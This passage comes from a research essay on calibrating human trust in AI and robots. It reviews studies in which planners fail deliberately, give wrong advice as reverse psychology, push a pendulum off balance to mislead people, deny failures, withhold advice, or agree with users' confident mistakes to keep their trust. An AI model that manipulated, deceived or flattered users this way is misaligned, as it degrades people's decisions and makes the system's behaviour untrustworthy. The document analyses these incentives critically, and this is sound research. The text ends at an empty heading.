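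The failures also often did not work. If the team never loses points on the can and bottles, its total can be negative only when the robot tries the glass. An average of −1.36 then means the simulated people let the robot try it in at least 17 percent of runs.

The deliberate failures were tested only in simulation. The trust model used data from people who saw the robot fail, but none of them worked with a robot that failed on purpose to change their minds. Other human studies suggest two complications. In *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability*, Violette, Wu and colleagues (2026) had people watch videos of a robot and then bet money on either the robot or a coin toss. They found that later successes restored confidence lost through a failure, so a robot that failed early might have to fail again before each risky task. *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions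 on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025) reports that people's willingness to reallocate tasks drops after as few as two errors. A damaged reputation matters little in the simulation, because no work remains once the table is clear.

### Saying so instead

A robot could tell the person that it will probably drop the glass. Chen and colleagues point out that human teammates would use language to set expectations, but their robot arm could not speak. The planner chose to fail deliberately from a list of actions that did not include a warning, so the result cannot show that deliberate failure works better than warning the person.

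Suppose the robot can warn the person about the glass without losing points, and the person believes it. The robot clears the bottles for 0.9 points and the can for 2, and the person moves the glass for 0, for a total of 2.9. Even if deliberate failures always persuaded the person to take the glass, the team would earn only 2. A warning could be about 12 percentage points less persuasive than the failures and still do as well. A warning about the glass also gives the person no reason to take over the can, whereas a dropped bottle lowers trust in the robot generally.

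But a planner will choose the warning only if its model of the person predicts that warnings work. The CRiDiT chatbot's standard warning usually left over-trust unchanged, and a planner trained on data like that might go back to dropping bottles. To rule this out, a designer needs both the best-effort condition and a way for the system to speak.

*Trust-Aware Assistance Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy* (Mangalindan, Rovira and Srivastava, 2024) is the closest test with people. Participants supervised a simulated robot that collected objects from shelves. The robot succeeded 97 percent of the time on easy objects and 75 percent on hard ones, where obstacles blocked its path. For each object, the robot could either try to collect it or ask the person to do so. The team earned 3 points for a success, lost 4 for a failure, earned 1 if the robot asked for help, and earned nothing if the person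 interrupted the robot.

In data from 33 people, the supervisor took over every time the robot asked. In the fitted model, asking for help with a hard object never lowered high trust, while failing with one lowered it a third of the time. The estimated chance that asking would turn low trust into high trust was 13 percent, with an uncertainty of 17 percentage points, so asking may not raise trust at all.

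Mangalindan and colleagues then computed a policy and tested it with 18 new participants. The median score was 84, compared with 69 for a robot that ignored trust. That robot never asked for help, because its expected score for attempting a hard object was 1.02 and asking earned 1. The experiment didn't include a robot that asked about every hard object, so it is clearer evidence for asking for help than for tracking trust. The robots also had no option to fail on purpose.

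The policy's requests for help depend on the person's estimated trust, so they do not tell users how reliable the robot is, either. The robot asks for help with a hard object only if it estimates the probability that the person's trust is high at 0.73 or less. Above that, it attempts the same kind of object without warning, though the chance of failure is still 25 percent. This follows from the score, because an attempt is worth about 1.18 points with a high-trust person, who lets the robot try 94 percent of the time, but only 0.54 with a low-trust person, who interrupts more often.

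*Trust-Aware Planning*, by Zahedi and Sreedharan (2023), makes a similar trade-off explicit. Explanations and easily understood plans take the robot extra effort, so it uses them while trust is low. Once the supervisor trusts it enough to watch less closely, it can switch to plans that take less effort but might have surprised them. A robot that can speak might also lie. *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (2025) compared a robot's responses to its own failures and found that long explanations were best at repairing lost trust, but denial was best at preventing the loss. A planner rewarded for the joint result would have a reason to deny its failures whenever the team does better with high trust.

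### When a planner can profit from distrust

Whether a planner benefits from honest advice can depend on what people do when they reject it. Suppose a system's answer to a yes-or-no question is right with probability 0.9, and a user follows its advice with probability t and otherwise does the opposite. Honest advice then leads to the right decision with probability 0.1 + 0.8t, and deliberately wrong advice with probability 0.9 − 0.8t. Wrong advice is better whenever t is below 0.5. At t = 0.2, honest advice leads to the right decision 26 percent of the time, and wrong advice 74 percent of the time.

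If the user instead ignores rejected advice and decides alone, with a 65 percent chance of being right, honest advice is always at least as good as wrong advice. At t = 0.2, the user is right 70 percent of the time with honest advice and 54 percent of the time with wrong advice.

Guo, Shi and Yang (2021), in *Reverse Psychology in Trust-Aware Human-Robot Interaction*, simulated a search of 15 sites in which a robot scans each site for threats and advises a person whether to put on heavy protective gear. Putting on the gear takes time, but going without it risks injury. When the simulated person did the opposite of advice they distrusted, the robot's planner deliberately gave bad advice at low trust, which lowered trust further. With accurate sensors, these teams scored better on average when trust started at 0.33 (−768) than when it started at 0.67 (−798). When the simulated person ignored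 distrusted advice instead, the planner did not manipulate them.

The manipulated team resembles the always-wrong system, but the team's users make good decisions by doing the opposite of what they are advised. Neither a calibration score nor a joint score gives the planner an incentive to stop manipulating them.

Guo and colleagues tried to correct this with a bonus for recommendations that matched the actual threat. The bonus shrank from about 30 points at the first site to almost nothing at the last. With high initial trust, the team lost only 3 points when the bonus was added. With low initial trust, the bonus raised final trust from 0.22 to 0.35, but the team lost 65 points. In that case, the planner still manipulated people near the end of the mission, when little of the bonus remained.

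In *ToP-ToM*, Yu, Serhan and Cangelosi (2023) found a less obvious problem with rewarding trust. They simulated a card game in which an opponent may lie about the cards they put down, and a robot that secretly knows the truth advises its partner whether to challenge. If the partner challenges, everyone sees the cards.

A planner rewarded only for the team's result used reverse psychology on distrustful partners. When the opponent was cheating, it advised against a challenge 3,484 times so that the partner would make one, which turned over the cards and exposed the bad advice. After Yu and colleagues added a reward for trust that applied only when trust was low, these cases fell to 192. But when the opponent was honest, cases in which the planner advised a challenge to prevent one rose from 454 to 1,468. The new reward reduced manipulation overall, but the partner could not discover most of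 what remained, because the cards stayed face-down.

With distrustful partners, it also reduced the share of correct decisions from 73 percent to 42 percent, below the 53 percent achieved with random advice.

People sometimes use reverse psychology on each other, but neither simulation shows how often users do the opposite of what a machine advises. Guessing wrong lowers the planner's score. In Guo and colleagues' low-trust condition with accurate sensors, a planner that expected people to do the opposite of its advice, when they actually ignored it, scored −809, compared with −711 for a planner with the correct model.

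### A robot that misleads people into doing more

Losey and Sadigh (2019), in *Robots that Take Advantage of Human Trust*, tested deliberately unhelpful robot behaviour on people. They use "trust" to mean a person's assumption that the robot's actions serve its task and are not meant to influence anyone, which is narrower than confidence in the robot's ability.

Their introductory example is a robot that can carry two plates at a time but brings only one, so that the person concludes that carrying plates is hard for it and fetches the rest. In one version, an honest robot brings all four plates over two rounds, earning 2.4 while the person earns 4. The misleading robot brings one plate and the person brings two, which raises the robot's reward to 2.8 but lowers the person's to 2, and their combined reward falls from 6.4 to 4.8. A planner scored on the combined reward would have been honest.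 The robot's best choice is also to bring all four plates when the person suspects manipulation and already expects carrying to be easy for the robot, because that person isn't fooled.

In the experiment, ten people helped a virtual robot keep a pendulum upright. In some trials, the robot pushed the pendulum off balance at the start to make the person take over. People put in significantly more effort in those trials, and the pendulum spent less time upright. On a 7-point scale, their agreement that the robot wanted to keep it upright was 3.45 for those trials, compared with 5.60 for the others, although that was still its goal. They reported understanding the robot about equally well in both kinds of trials.

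The robot was also rewarded for getting people involved, which might be a sensible goal in rehabilitation, where too much help can slow a patient's recovery. But designers who include involvement in a joint score can end up rewarding deception even when performance on the task gets worse, as it did here with the pendulum.

Deception can help both sides. In a simulation where a person and a robot push a table towards a goal, the robot first pushed it the wrong way to convince the person to do more of the work, and both did better as a result. This benefit depended on the person learning from the robot's behaviour. When the simulated person did not learn, the misleading robot could do worse than one that pushed the table towards the goal.

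### Planners from 2025 and 2026

More recent planners mostly influence people through the timing and content of advice. *When not to help* (Steyvers and Mayer, 2025) simulates an assistant whose advice is always right, but whose users pay less attention each time it tells them something they would have got right anyway. The planner is rewarded only for the user's correct decisions. In one run of 100 decisions, it advised only on unfamiliar tasks and users got 91 percent right, compared with 85 percent if it always advised and 77 percent if it never did.

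In that run, users never made mistakes on familiar tasks, so the planner's silence did them no harm. In another setting, they were wrong on 10 percent of familiar tasks, and the planner still stayed silent about them. Accuracy was 82.5 percent, against 80.6 percent with constant advice. To keep people's attention for harder tasks, the planner let them make errors it could have prevented.

Withholding advice is riskier when a person's health is involved. *Personalized and Trust-Aware Health Recommendation Policies for a Construction Workplace* (Mollabagher, Gautam and colleagues, 2026) models a system that reads workers' wearable sensors and suggests breaks. Its score combines lost health with lost working time. Workers follow a suggestion with a probability equal to their trust. That trust rises if their health still looks bad an hour later and falls if it looks fine. A worker who takes a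 useful break and recovers may therefore conclude that the break was unnecessary.

For workers who judged the advice strictly and changed their minds quickly, the long-term planner usually made fewer suggestions and waited until their health had declined further. Mollabagher and colleagues suggest that it may have been avoiding a rapid loss of trust. A simpler planner that looked only two steps ahead gave some workers no advice because advice would have raised their trust, and they would then have taken more breaks and lost more working time. All these workers were simulated, and tests with real workers are still to come.

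An advisor can also protect trust by agreeing with people. Amin, Yin and Khanna (2026), in *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!*, assume that people ignore an AI's advice when they feel confident but still notice whether it agrees with them. The more often it disagrees, the less they rely on it when they are unsure.

Suppose a user is confident on half of a set of yes-or-no questions and gets 80 percent of those right, but only 50 percent of the rest. The AI is right 90 percent of the time on both. If it answers honestly, and its errors are unrelated to the user's, it disagrees on 26 percent of the confident questions. The user then accepts its advice on 74 percent of the other questions and gets 79.6 percent of them right. If the AI instead agrees with every confident answer, the user accepts all of its advice on the other questions and gets 90 percent of them right. Conforming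 in this way raises the joint score, measured as total accuracy, from 79.8 to 85 percent, even though the AI repeats all of the user's confident mistakes.

The result depends on the assumption that users trust the AI more when it agrees with them. If users instead learned the right answers and trusted the AI according to how often it had been right on the questions they felt confident about, honesty would give the better result, 83 percent against 81. Amin and colleagues cite experiments in which agreement had a disproportionate effect on trust, which gives their assumption some support, at least where people don't soon find out who was right. They propose switching between two models, one trained to agree with confident users and one trained to help unsure users. On a benchmark that used real people's accuracy and confidence but simulated their reliance on the AI, this raised team accuracy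 by up to 9 percent over an ordinary accurate model.

A system's incentive to cultivate reliance can also depend on how far ahead it plans. In *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, Oberman (2026) analyses an advisor that earns approval in each round and whose users rely on it more as they use it. In one example, the advisor's best strategy never cultivates reliance in 15-round sessions but does in 16-round sessions. Resetting the advisor's memory often enough removes the incentive. The advisor is rewarded for approval rather than for a joint result, but the same concern applies to any reward that depends on future reliance.

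Some researchers would still set a target for trust, but a looser one. *Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming* (2026) recommends "trust satisficing", which means keeping trust sufficient for the task. If "sufficient" sets only a minimum, complete trust in everything meets the target, just as it would satisfy any objective that penalizes only under-trust.

### The 100 tasks under a joint score

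Take the 50 easy and 50 hard tasks again, with users who delegate a task when their trust exceeds their own success rate of 65 percent. The joint score is the number of tasks done correctly, by either the user or the system:

| Outcome | Tasks delegated | Right in total |
|---|---|---|
| Informative trust | 50 easy | 77.5 |
| Steering, with the user doing the hard tasks | 50 easy | 77.5 |
| Conforming | 25 easy | 71.25 |
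| Uniform trust | all 100 | 70 |
| Levelling down | none | 65 |
| Always wrong | none | 65 |

Levelling down and constant failure are no better than having no system, so scoring the joint result rules them out for users who respond this way. Uniform trust loses 7.5 right answers. Steering ties with informative trust if the user does the hard tasks alone, but scores far worse if nobody does them.

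Conforming results in 6.25 fewer right answers. But users never delegate the 75 tasks on which they distrust the system, so it gains from doing its best on those tasks only if users somehow find out, as with the Brier reward at k = 1.

Failing on purpose to lower users' general trust would do more harm than good here. Users who trust the system at 0.9 on everything would stop delegating the hard tasks, which gains 7.5 right answers, but they would also stop delegating the easy ones, which loses 12.5. The robot with the wine glass was in an unusual position because it faced one task where failure would be disastrous and could lower trust by failing only at low-stakes ones.

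The joint score also requires only that trust fall on the right side of the user's threshold, not that it be accurate. Trust of 1 on easy tasks and 0 on hard ones earns the same 77.5 as informative trust. The outcome therefore depends heavily on the planner's model of the user. If the planner wrongly estimates that users succeed alone only 45 percent of the time, it will predict 70 right answers when they delegate everything and 67.5 when they keep the hard tasks. It will then encourage trust above 0.65 on hard tasks, and users will get 70 right instead of 77.5. Users who know that the system is right on 90 percent of easy tasks and 50 percent of hard ones can compare those figures with their own ability, even if the planner's estimate of it is wrong.

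## Does lowering trust help users tell right answers from wrong ones?

A planner scored on a team's joint result may lower people's trust whenever that improves the result, while a fixed standard rewards lower trust only where trust was too high. Warnings are the easiest way to lower trust. After reading one, a user may accept fewer wrong answers because they have become better at spotting them, or because they accept fewer answers of any kind.

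### Caution and judgement

Signal detection theory measures the two changes separately. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023), in *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News*, explain how it applies to news headlines, and it also fits advice from an AI system. Right answers tend to seem more believable to the user than wrong ones, but the two ranges overlap, so the user needs a cut-off and accepts any answer above it. Sensitivity is the difference in believability between the average right answer and the average wrong answer. Response bias is how strict the cut-off is.

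Let H be the share of right advice that a user accepts and F the share of wrong advice. If believability follows a bell curve with the same spread for right and wrong answers, then

sensitivity = z(H) − z(F)

response bias = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

where z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations from the middle of the curve, so that z(0.5) = 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. A user with zero sensitivity accepts right and wrong advice equally often, which is what to expect if a general warning leaves them with the same trust in every answer. A positive bias means that the user is reluctant to accept advice.

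*Beyond AI advice* (2026) connects these rates to accuracy. If a person alone is right with probability h and the AI with probability a, and their errors are unrelated, then on a yes-or-no question the person's final answer is right with probability

ha + h(1 − a)(1 − F) + (1 − h)aH

The first term covers cases where the person and the advice are both right. The second covers wrong advice that the person rejects, and the third covers right advice that corrects the person's mistake. H and F therefore matter only when the person and the advice disagree. The table applies the formula to a person who is right 65 percent of the time without advice.

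| | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | Sensitivity | Bias | Final accuracy if AI is right 70% of the time | Final accuracy if AI is right 50% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the warning | 69% | 31% | 1 | 0 | 75.9% | 67.1% |
| More caution | 50% | 16% | 1 | 0.5 | 74.2% | 68.6% |
| Better judgement | 84% | 16% | 2 | 0 | 82.5% | 74.6% |

Both changes halve how often users accept wrong advice, so they would look equally successful in an experiment that measured only over-reliance. With the better AI, however, caution lowers accuracy by almost two percentage points, while better judgement raises it by more than six.

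### Warnings on a language model's advice

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, tested three ways of making people more careful with a language model. They recruited 400 people online to answer two hard logical-reasoning questions from the LSAT, the American law-school entrance test, and estimate how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in two photographed jars. People answered alone first, then saw advice from GPT-4o and answered again, with a small bonus for being right. The researchers chose at random whether the advice was good or bad, so the LSAT advice was wrong about half the time.

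One group saw the model's advice unchanged. A second saw the same advice followed by a fixed disclaimer asking them to verify the information. A third saw pink or red highlighting on words the model had given a low probability. The fourth saw an "implicit answer", which gave the reasoning but left people to work out the conclusion.

Like the formula above, the analysis covers only cases where a person's first answer differed from the advice. Advice about the jars counted as right if it was better than the person's own estimate, and here people count as accepting it if they moved more than halfway towards it. The last two columns show sensitivity and bias, calculated from the published acceptance rates.

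| Task and version | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | Sensitivity | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSAT, plain advice | 66% | 56% | 0.26 | −0.28 |
| LSAT, disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 0.70 | −0.20 |
| LSAT, highlighting | 52% | 38% | 0.36 | 0.13 |
| LSAT, implicit answer | 58% | 37% | 0.53 | 0.07 |
| Jars, plain advice | 80% | 61% | 0.56 | −0.56 |
| Jars, disclaimer | 74% | 53% | 0.57 | −0.36 |
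| Jars, highlighting | 80% | 58% | 0.64 | −0.52 |
| Jars, implicit answer | 45% | 45% | 0 | 0.13 |

On the LSAT, all three interventions reduced over-reliance, but with highlighting and the implicit answer people also accepted less right advice, though neither drop was statistically significant by itself. Highlighting cut acceptance of wrong advice by 18 percentage points and of right advice by 14. Even if everyone who rejected wrong advice already had the right answer, highlighting would improve accuracy only if the advice was wrong in more than about 44 percent of disagreements. On the jars, the implicit answer removed people's ability to tell good advice from bad, perhaps because many skipped the arithmetic.

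Only the disclaimer did better on both counts, and only on the LSAT. Bo and colleagues judged success by the ratio of right advice accepted to wrong advice accepted, which rose from 1.17 to 1.62. This ratio is a risky measure because caution alone can raise it. In the worked example above, it goes from 2.2 to 3.2 when users become stricter without getting any better at judging. This objection doesn't apply to the LSAT result, since sensitivity rose a good deal and bias hardly changed. The evidence is still weak, because each group produced only about 170 disagreements on the LSAT, and this was the only one of the 12 comparisons of the ratio across both tasks to reach statistical significance. On the jars, the same disclaimer made people more cautious but no better at telling right advice from wrong.

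The disclaimer's wording was the same for right and wrong advice, so people couldn't use it to tell which answers to doubt. Any gain in sensitivity had to come from people checking the advice themselves. That may explain the difference between the tasks, since a person can reread a logical argument and find the flaw but has much less to check in a photograph of a jar. It also suggests that such a disclaimer will do little for users who can't judge the answer at all. Bo and colleagues expect its effect to fade with long use, as people learn to ignore a warning that never changes.

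None of the interventions significantly changed people's final accuracy. On the LSAT, accuracy rose from 36.0 percent before the advice to 46.1 percent after it. It would have reached 62.1 percent if people had always chosen correctly between their own answer and the advised one. Their confidence rose more when they chose wrongly about whether to follow the advice than when they chose correctly. With the disclaimer, however, people who followed wrong LSAT advice gained less confidence than those who followed right advice.

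### Telling people that an AI misjudges itself

A general disclaimer contains no information about the system, so a more specific warning might do better. Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, tested a specific warning in two experiments with 126 people each. Participants judged whether a photograph showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco, which people get right about 65 percent of the time without help. They gave an answer, saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and could then change their answer. The AI was right on 70 percent of the photographs for everyone, but its average stated confidence was 60 percent for some people, 70 for others and 80 for the rest.

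In the first experiment, participants practised on ten photographs without learning the right answers. In the second, the researchers told them whether the AI was overconfident, underconfident or well calibrated, showed them after each practice photograph whether they had been right, and gave them the AI's overall accuracy at the end. Everyone then worked through 30 more photographs without feedback. The results for the overconfident AI were:

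| | Without help | With help |
|---|---|---|
| Recognised that the AI was overconfident | 26% | 74% |
| Trust in the AI's predictions, from 1 to 7 | 5.2 | 4.4 |
| Switched to the AI's answer | 70% | 46% |
| Misuse (switching to a wrong answer) | 41% | 32% |
| Disuse (not switching to a right answer) | 73% | 80% |
| Gain in accuracy from the AI, in percentage points | 7.2 | 8.0 |

The help did what it was designed to do, in that most people now understood the AI's confidence correctly. But their decisions improved very little. Misuse fell, disuse rose, and the difference in accuracy was well within chance. (The disuse rate seems to include photographs on which people already agreed with the AI, which would explain why it is so high. For that reason, the table doesn't give sensitivity directly.)

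The underconfident AI gives the clearest sign that people responded with general distrust. When people learned that it was more accurate than it sounded, their average trust in its predictions fell from 5.0 to 4.4, even though they had reason to trust it more, and they used its right answers no more than before. Li and colleagues suggest that people see misjudged confidence in a machine as they would in a colleague, as arrogance or lack of skill. The wording may also have contributed, because the researchers explained overconfidence with the example of an AI that claims 90 percent confidence and achieves 70 percent accuracy, a gap twice as large as the real one.

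Correct confidence helped much more than a warning about incorrect confidence. With the well-calibrated AI, people gained 11.9 percentage points in the first experiment and 12.5 in the second. This favours the first of the three views, that the system should be rewarded for stating its confidence honestly, at least when the developer can achieve that. A warning is a poor substitute because users have to work out how to correct each stated confidence level, and most people seem to discount the answers too.

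### Games that teach people to spot false news

Researchers have studied the difference between caution and judgement more thoroughly for misinformation than for AI advice. This evidence is indirect, because it concerns headlines rather than a system's answers, but misinformation training has the same aim of getting people to believe fewer false claims without believing fewer true ones.

The best-known example is *Bad News*, a browser game that more than a million people have played. Players spread misinformation themselves and learn six common techniques, such as impersonating people and using emotional language. Early evaluations reported success because players rated false headlines as less reliable after the game. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham reanalysed five studies of *Bad News* and a similar game, *Go Viral!*, using signal detection methods. Where the true and false headlines were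 comparable, the games made players more inclined to call all news false without improving their ability to tell the two apart. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham also cite a 2020 experiment in which a general warning about misleading posts on social media reduced belief in true headlines as well as false ones.

Supporters of these games have since responded with a much larger analysis, *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2025), which combined 33 experiments with 37,025 people and found that both games and videos improved discrimination without making people more sceptical overall. But *The Impact of Prebunking Interventions Against Misinformation on Discrimination Ability and Criterion*, which combined 30 experiments with 30,530 people, found that media-literacy training and games of this kind made people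 more sceptical overall without improving discrimination. It also found that paying people for correct judgements improved discrimination without changing how sceptical they were.

The size of the first analysis is less reassuring than it seems, because all 33 experiments come from one extended research group, as Stafford points out in *Helping people spot misinformation*. If they share a flaw, such as false headlines that are unrealistically easy to recognise, adding more of them won't remove it. He also notes that an independent study in 2024 collected new data and again found that people became more sceptical but no better at telling true from false. Even so, the larger analysis moved him some way back towards thinking the training works.

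A study of 1,002 people in India found a moderate improvement in discrimination after *Bad News*, but a newer experiment did not. In the earlier study, everyone saw one set of headlines before the game and another afterwards, so the second set may just have been easier. *Re-examining the bad news game* (Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, 2025) repeated the test with 150 Indian participants and swapped the two sets for half of them. The chance that a player rated a random true headline above a random false one was 73 percent before the game and 72 percent after it. Easier headlines can't fully explain the earlier improvement, because participants who saw the sets in the original order did not improve either.

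Seabrooke and colleagues suggest several reasons why the game fails to sharpen judgement, and two of them apply to warnings about AI. The game teaches people to recognise unreliable news and hardly mentions reliable news. It also teaches signs that may not separate the two, since reputable newspapers also publish polarising stories. Similarly, a warning that AI systems state falsehoods confidently won't help users much if those systems state truths just as confidently.

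Feedback looks more promising, though the gains so far are small. In *Feedback Exercises Boost Discernment of Misinformation for Gamified Inoculation Interventions*, Leder, Schellinger and colleagues added exercises that told players whether their judgements were right. According to the signal detection figures that Seabrooke and colleagues report, the exercises slightly improved discrimination in an experiment with 2,558 people, and players shifted towards scepticism less than half as much as after the game alone. In a later experiment, discrimination rose a little more and players became slightly less sceptical. Users of an AI system, however, often never find out whether an answer was right.

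### When blanket caution is right

Caution can still help users even if they get no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. In the first table, caution lowered accuracy when the AI was right 70 percent of the time but raised it when the AI was right only half the time. *Beyond AI advice* describes the general pattern, in which taking more advice helps when the AI is more accurate than the person and can hurt when the person is more accurate. A designer who knows that a system is less accurate than its users, but not which of its answers are wrong, has good reason to discourage them from relying on it.

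The argument is stronger when some mistakes do more harm than others. With the AI that is right 70 percent of the time, cautious users make more mistakes in total, but they are less likely to abandon a right answer for a wrong one. If that mistake is more than about 1.6 times as harmful as failing to take good advice, cautious users do better overall. For example, a patient who stops a necessary drug because of wrong advice may be hurt far more than one who ignores a helpful suggestion.

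Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *One AI Signal, Many Human Judgments*, make the strongest version of this case with a model of how news spreads. People judge one after another whether a story is true. Each has a private impression that is right with probability q, sees an AI's verdict, and sees what earlier people decided. If they believe that the AI is at least as accurate as they are, the first person follows its verdict whatever their own impression, and so does everyone after them. Nobody's private impression ever enters the record, and the crowd is exactly as accurate as the AI. If they believe that the AI is less accurate than they are, the early judgements still reveal what people think, and the crowd can correct the AI's mistakes. It then ends up right with probability

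[πq + (1 − π)q²] / (1 − q + q²)

where π is the AI's true accuracy. With q = 0.7, this gives:

| AI's true accuracy | Crowd's accuracy if people follow the AI | Crowd's accuracy if people trust it less than themselves |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 55% | 77% |
| 70% | 70% | 81% |
| 85% | 85% | 85% |
| 90% | 90% | 86% |

The crowd loses 22 percentage points by over-trusting the weakest AI, which leaves it worse off than with no AI, but only 4 by under-trusting the best one. The crowd should let the AI lead only if it is right more than 84.5 percent of the time. That threshold rises to about 96 percent if spreading a falsehood is four times as bad as missing a truth.

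However, the size of this asymmetry comes from the crowd. A single person who is right 70 percent of the time loses 15 points by following the weakest AI and 20 by ignoring the best one. But following a system can leave a single person worse off than before they had it, which ignoring it cannot do. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports an experiment in which this happened. People with access to AI advice got about 18 percentage points fewer questions right than people without it. They were also less likely to decline to answer and much more confident.

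There are two serious objections to lowering everyone's trust on these grounds. The first is that people may not trust the system too much to begin with. Lu and colleagues fitted their model to an earlier experiment in which groups of 11 people judged news stories. The AI was right 75 percent of the time and people's own impressions only about 52 percent, so they would have done well to follow the AI. But those who formed an impression first gave the AI's verdict about half as much weight as their own. A general warning would have made the average participant's mistake worse, even if it helped the roughly one fifth who gave the AI's verdict at least as much weight as their own.

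News readers seem to have a similar starting point. *Spotting false news and doubting true news* (Pfänder and Altay, 2025) combined studies with 194,438 participants from 40 countries and found that people were better at recognising false news as false than true news as true. Since most people also see far more true news than false, further scepticism is likely to cause more errors than it prevents.

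The second objection is that users should consider potential harm when deciding whether to act on an answer, not when estimating how reliable the system is. Suppose a system is right 70 percent of the time. A person choosing a film can reasonably follow it, but a person checking a drug dose shouldn't. Both can set their trust at 0.7 and require different levels of reliability before acting. If the system pushes everyone's trust down to 0.4 to protect the second person, the first loses useful advice, and neither knows how reliable the system is.

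This objection assumes that people raise their threshold when more is at stake, but the evidence for that is weak. In the experiment on saying "I don't know", higher stakes reduced the extra confidence people gained from the AI but did not significantly reduce the loss of accuracy. If users of a dangerous system can't or won't adjust, a blanket warning may be the designer's best tool, and it is a reasonable stopgap while the system is often wrong and hard to check. But this is a poor reason to build a permanent preference for low trust into a trust-calibration target, because the same warning becomes harmful once the system is more accurate than its users.

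### What an experiment has to measure

An experiment must at least record how often people accept right advice and how often they accept wrong advice, and many do not report both. Several of the earlier reliance experiments listed in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) measured only whether people accepted or relied on incorrect answers. One experiment that gave people a difficult quiz and a chatbot that mixed made-up answers with correct ones did separate sensitivity from response bias.

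Comparing average ratings of right and wrong answers isn't enough to measure discernment either. *Mean rating difference scores are poor measures of discernment* (Higham, Modirrousta-Galian and Seabrooke, 2024) shows that the difference between two averages depends partly on where people set their cut-offs, so it can change even when discernment doesn't. In the worked example, the gap between the shares of right and wrong advice that users accept shrinks from 38 to 34 percentage points as they become more cautious, though their sensitivity stays at 1.

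They recommend asking for a rating of each item and using every point on the scale as a possible cut-off. Plotting H against F for all the cut-offs gives a curve, and the area under it is the chance that a random right answer gets a higher rating than a random wrong one. An area of 0.5 means people can't tell right answers from wrong ones, and 1 means they always can. For an AI system, the rating can be the user's trust in each answer. This measure doesn't depend on how strict people are or on the bell-curve assumption behind the simpler formula.

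Explaining a change in bias also requires an experiment that records both trust ratings and choices. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham caution that people may accept less either because they have raised their cut-off or because everything now seems less believable. If users still state a trust of 0.7 but accept fewer answers, they have become stricter about acting on them, which may suit the stakes. If their stated trust has dropped to 0.4 while the system is right 70 percent of the time, the warning has given them a false belief.

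The choice of questions matters as much as the measure. In the first study of *Bad News*, the true headlines were so well known that players rated them near the top of the scale before the game, while the researchers had invented the false ones. An experiment therefore needs many right and wrong answers of similar difficulty. Participants should see different sets of answers before and after the warning, with half seeing the two sets in the opposite order. A comparison group should see the same material without the warning.

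People should give their own answer before seeing the advice, so that the researchers can identify disagreements. Bo and colleagues acknowledge that answering first makes people think harder than they might in ordinary use. Comparison with a separate group that sees the advice immediately would show how much difference answering first makes.

An AI system that adapts to its score could also raise users' measured sensitivity by making its wrong answers absurd, just as a conforming system raises resolution by failing where people expect it to. To prevent this, researchers can collect the answers in advance and show the same ones with and without the warning, so that any difference in sensitivity comes from the users.

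## Should a system's reliability be fitted to what users expect?

A system that fails wherever people expect it to fail makes them look like good judges without helping them. Yet people do benefit when they can anticipate a system's failures, and a designer may reasonably give up some accuracy for that. Three practices can look alike because each fits reliability to expectations. On the 100 tasks, where users succeed alone 65 percent of the time, they have very different effects:

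- Failing where users expect failure: the conforming system fails on the 75 tasks where users don't trust it. Users get no extra right answers in return.
- Keeping errors where users have learned to find them: a developer picks a new version that still fails mostly on hard tasks over a more accurate one that fails in new places. Users can keep delegating the easy tasks safely.
- Improving first where users already rely on the system: suppose a developer can gain four right answers on either the easy or the hard tasks. On the easy tasks, users get all four. On the hard tasks, reliability rises only from 50 to 58 percent, so users still do better alone and gain nothing.

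Only deliberate failure gives up performance without any gain to the user.

### Updates that move the errors

*A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) describes a doctor who uses a system to predict which patients will return to hospital. The system is 95 percent accurate, and over a year she learns that she can trust it on elderly patients. The developer then installs a version that is 98 percent accurate but makes mistakes on elderly patients. The doctor doesn't know about these mistakes, so she may make wrong decisions about some of those patients.

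They tested the idea in an online game in which workers and an AI called Marvin judged whether objects were defective. Workers earned 4 cents for accepting a correct recommendation, lost 16 for accepting a wrong one, and earned nothing for working out the answer themselves. Marvin was right 80 percent of the time and made its mistakes on objects with certain visible features, such as blue squares. Accepting every recommendation therefore earned nothing on average, and workers could make money only by learning which objects Marvin got wrong.

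Halfway through the 150 objects, Marvin's accuracy rose to 85 percent. Teams did better if the remaining errors were a subset of the old ones, such as small blue squares. If the update introduced errors in new places, teams did worse than with no update. The payoffs help explain this. A worker who always knew where Marvin erred would earn 3.2 cents per object before the update and 3.4 cents after it, a gain of 15 cents over the last 75 objects, but a single mistaken acceptance costs 16 cents. With a milder penalty for mistakes, the same update might have helped.

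Bansal and colleagues measure the compatibility of an update as

C = (tasks that both versions get right) / (tasks that the old version gets right)

Ordinary retraining does not ensure high compatibility. In one experiment, researchers trained classifiers to predict reoffending, loan defaults and hospital deaths, first on 200 examples and then on 5,000. The larger training set always produced a better classifier, but its compatibility with the old one ranged from 0.76 down to 0.40. At 0.40, the new classifier got wrong 60 percent of the cases the old one had got right.

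Their remedy adds a penalty to the usual training loss L:

new loss = L + λD

D equals L on examples the old version got right and zero on all others, so each example the old version got right counts 1 + λ times. As λ rises, compatibility at first improves with little loss of accuracy, but high compatibility can reduce accuracy considerably. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020), which adapts the method to individual users, describes the same trade-off.

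This method never rewards an error, since a version that fixes every old mistake and makes no new ones scores a perfect 1. A system that switched from full effort to conforming would keep only 22.5 of its 70 right answers, for a score of 0.32. But Bansal and colleagues also define "local" compatibility, under which an update only has to preserve right answers on tasks where the user trusts the system. The conforming system passes that test because it changes nothing on the 25 trusted tasks. A designer who uses the local definition must therefore also reward accuracy on the other tasks.

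### Recent language models also lose right answers

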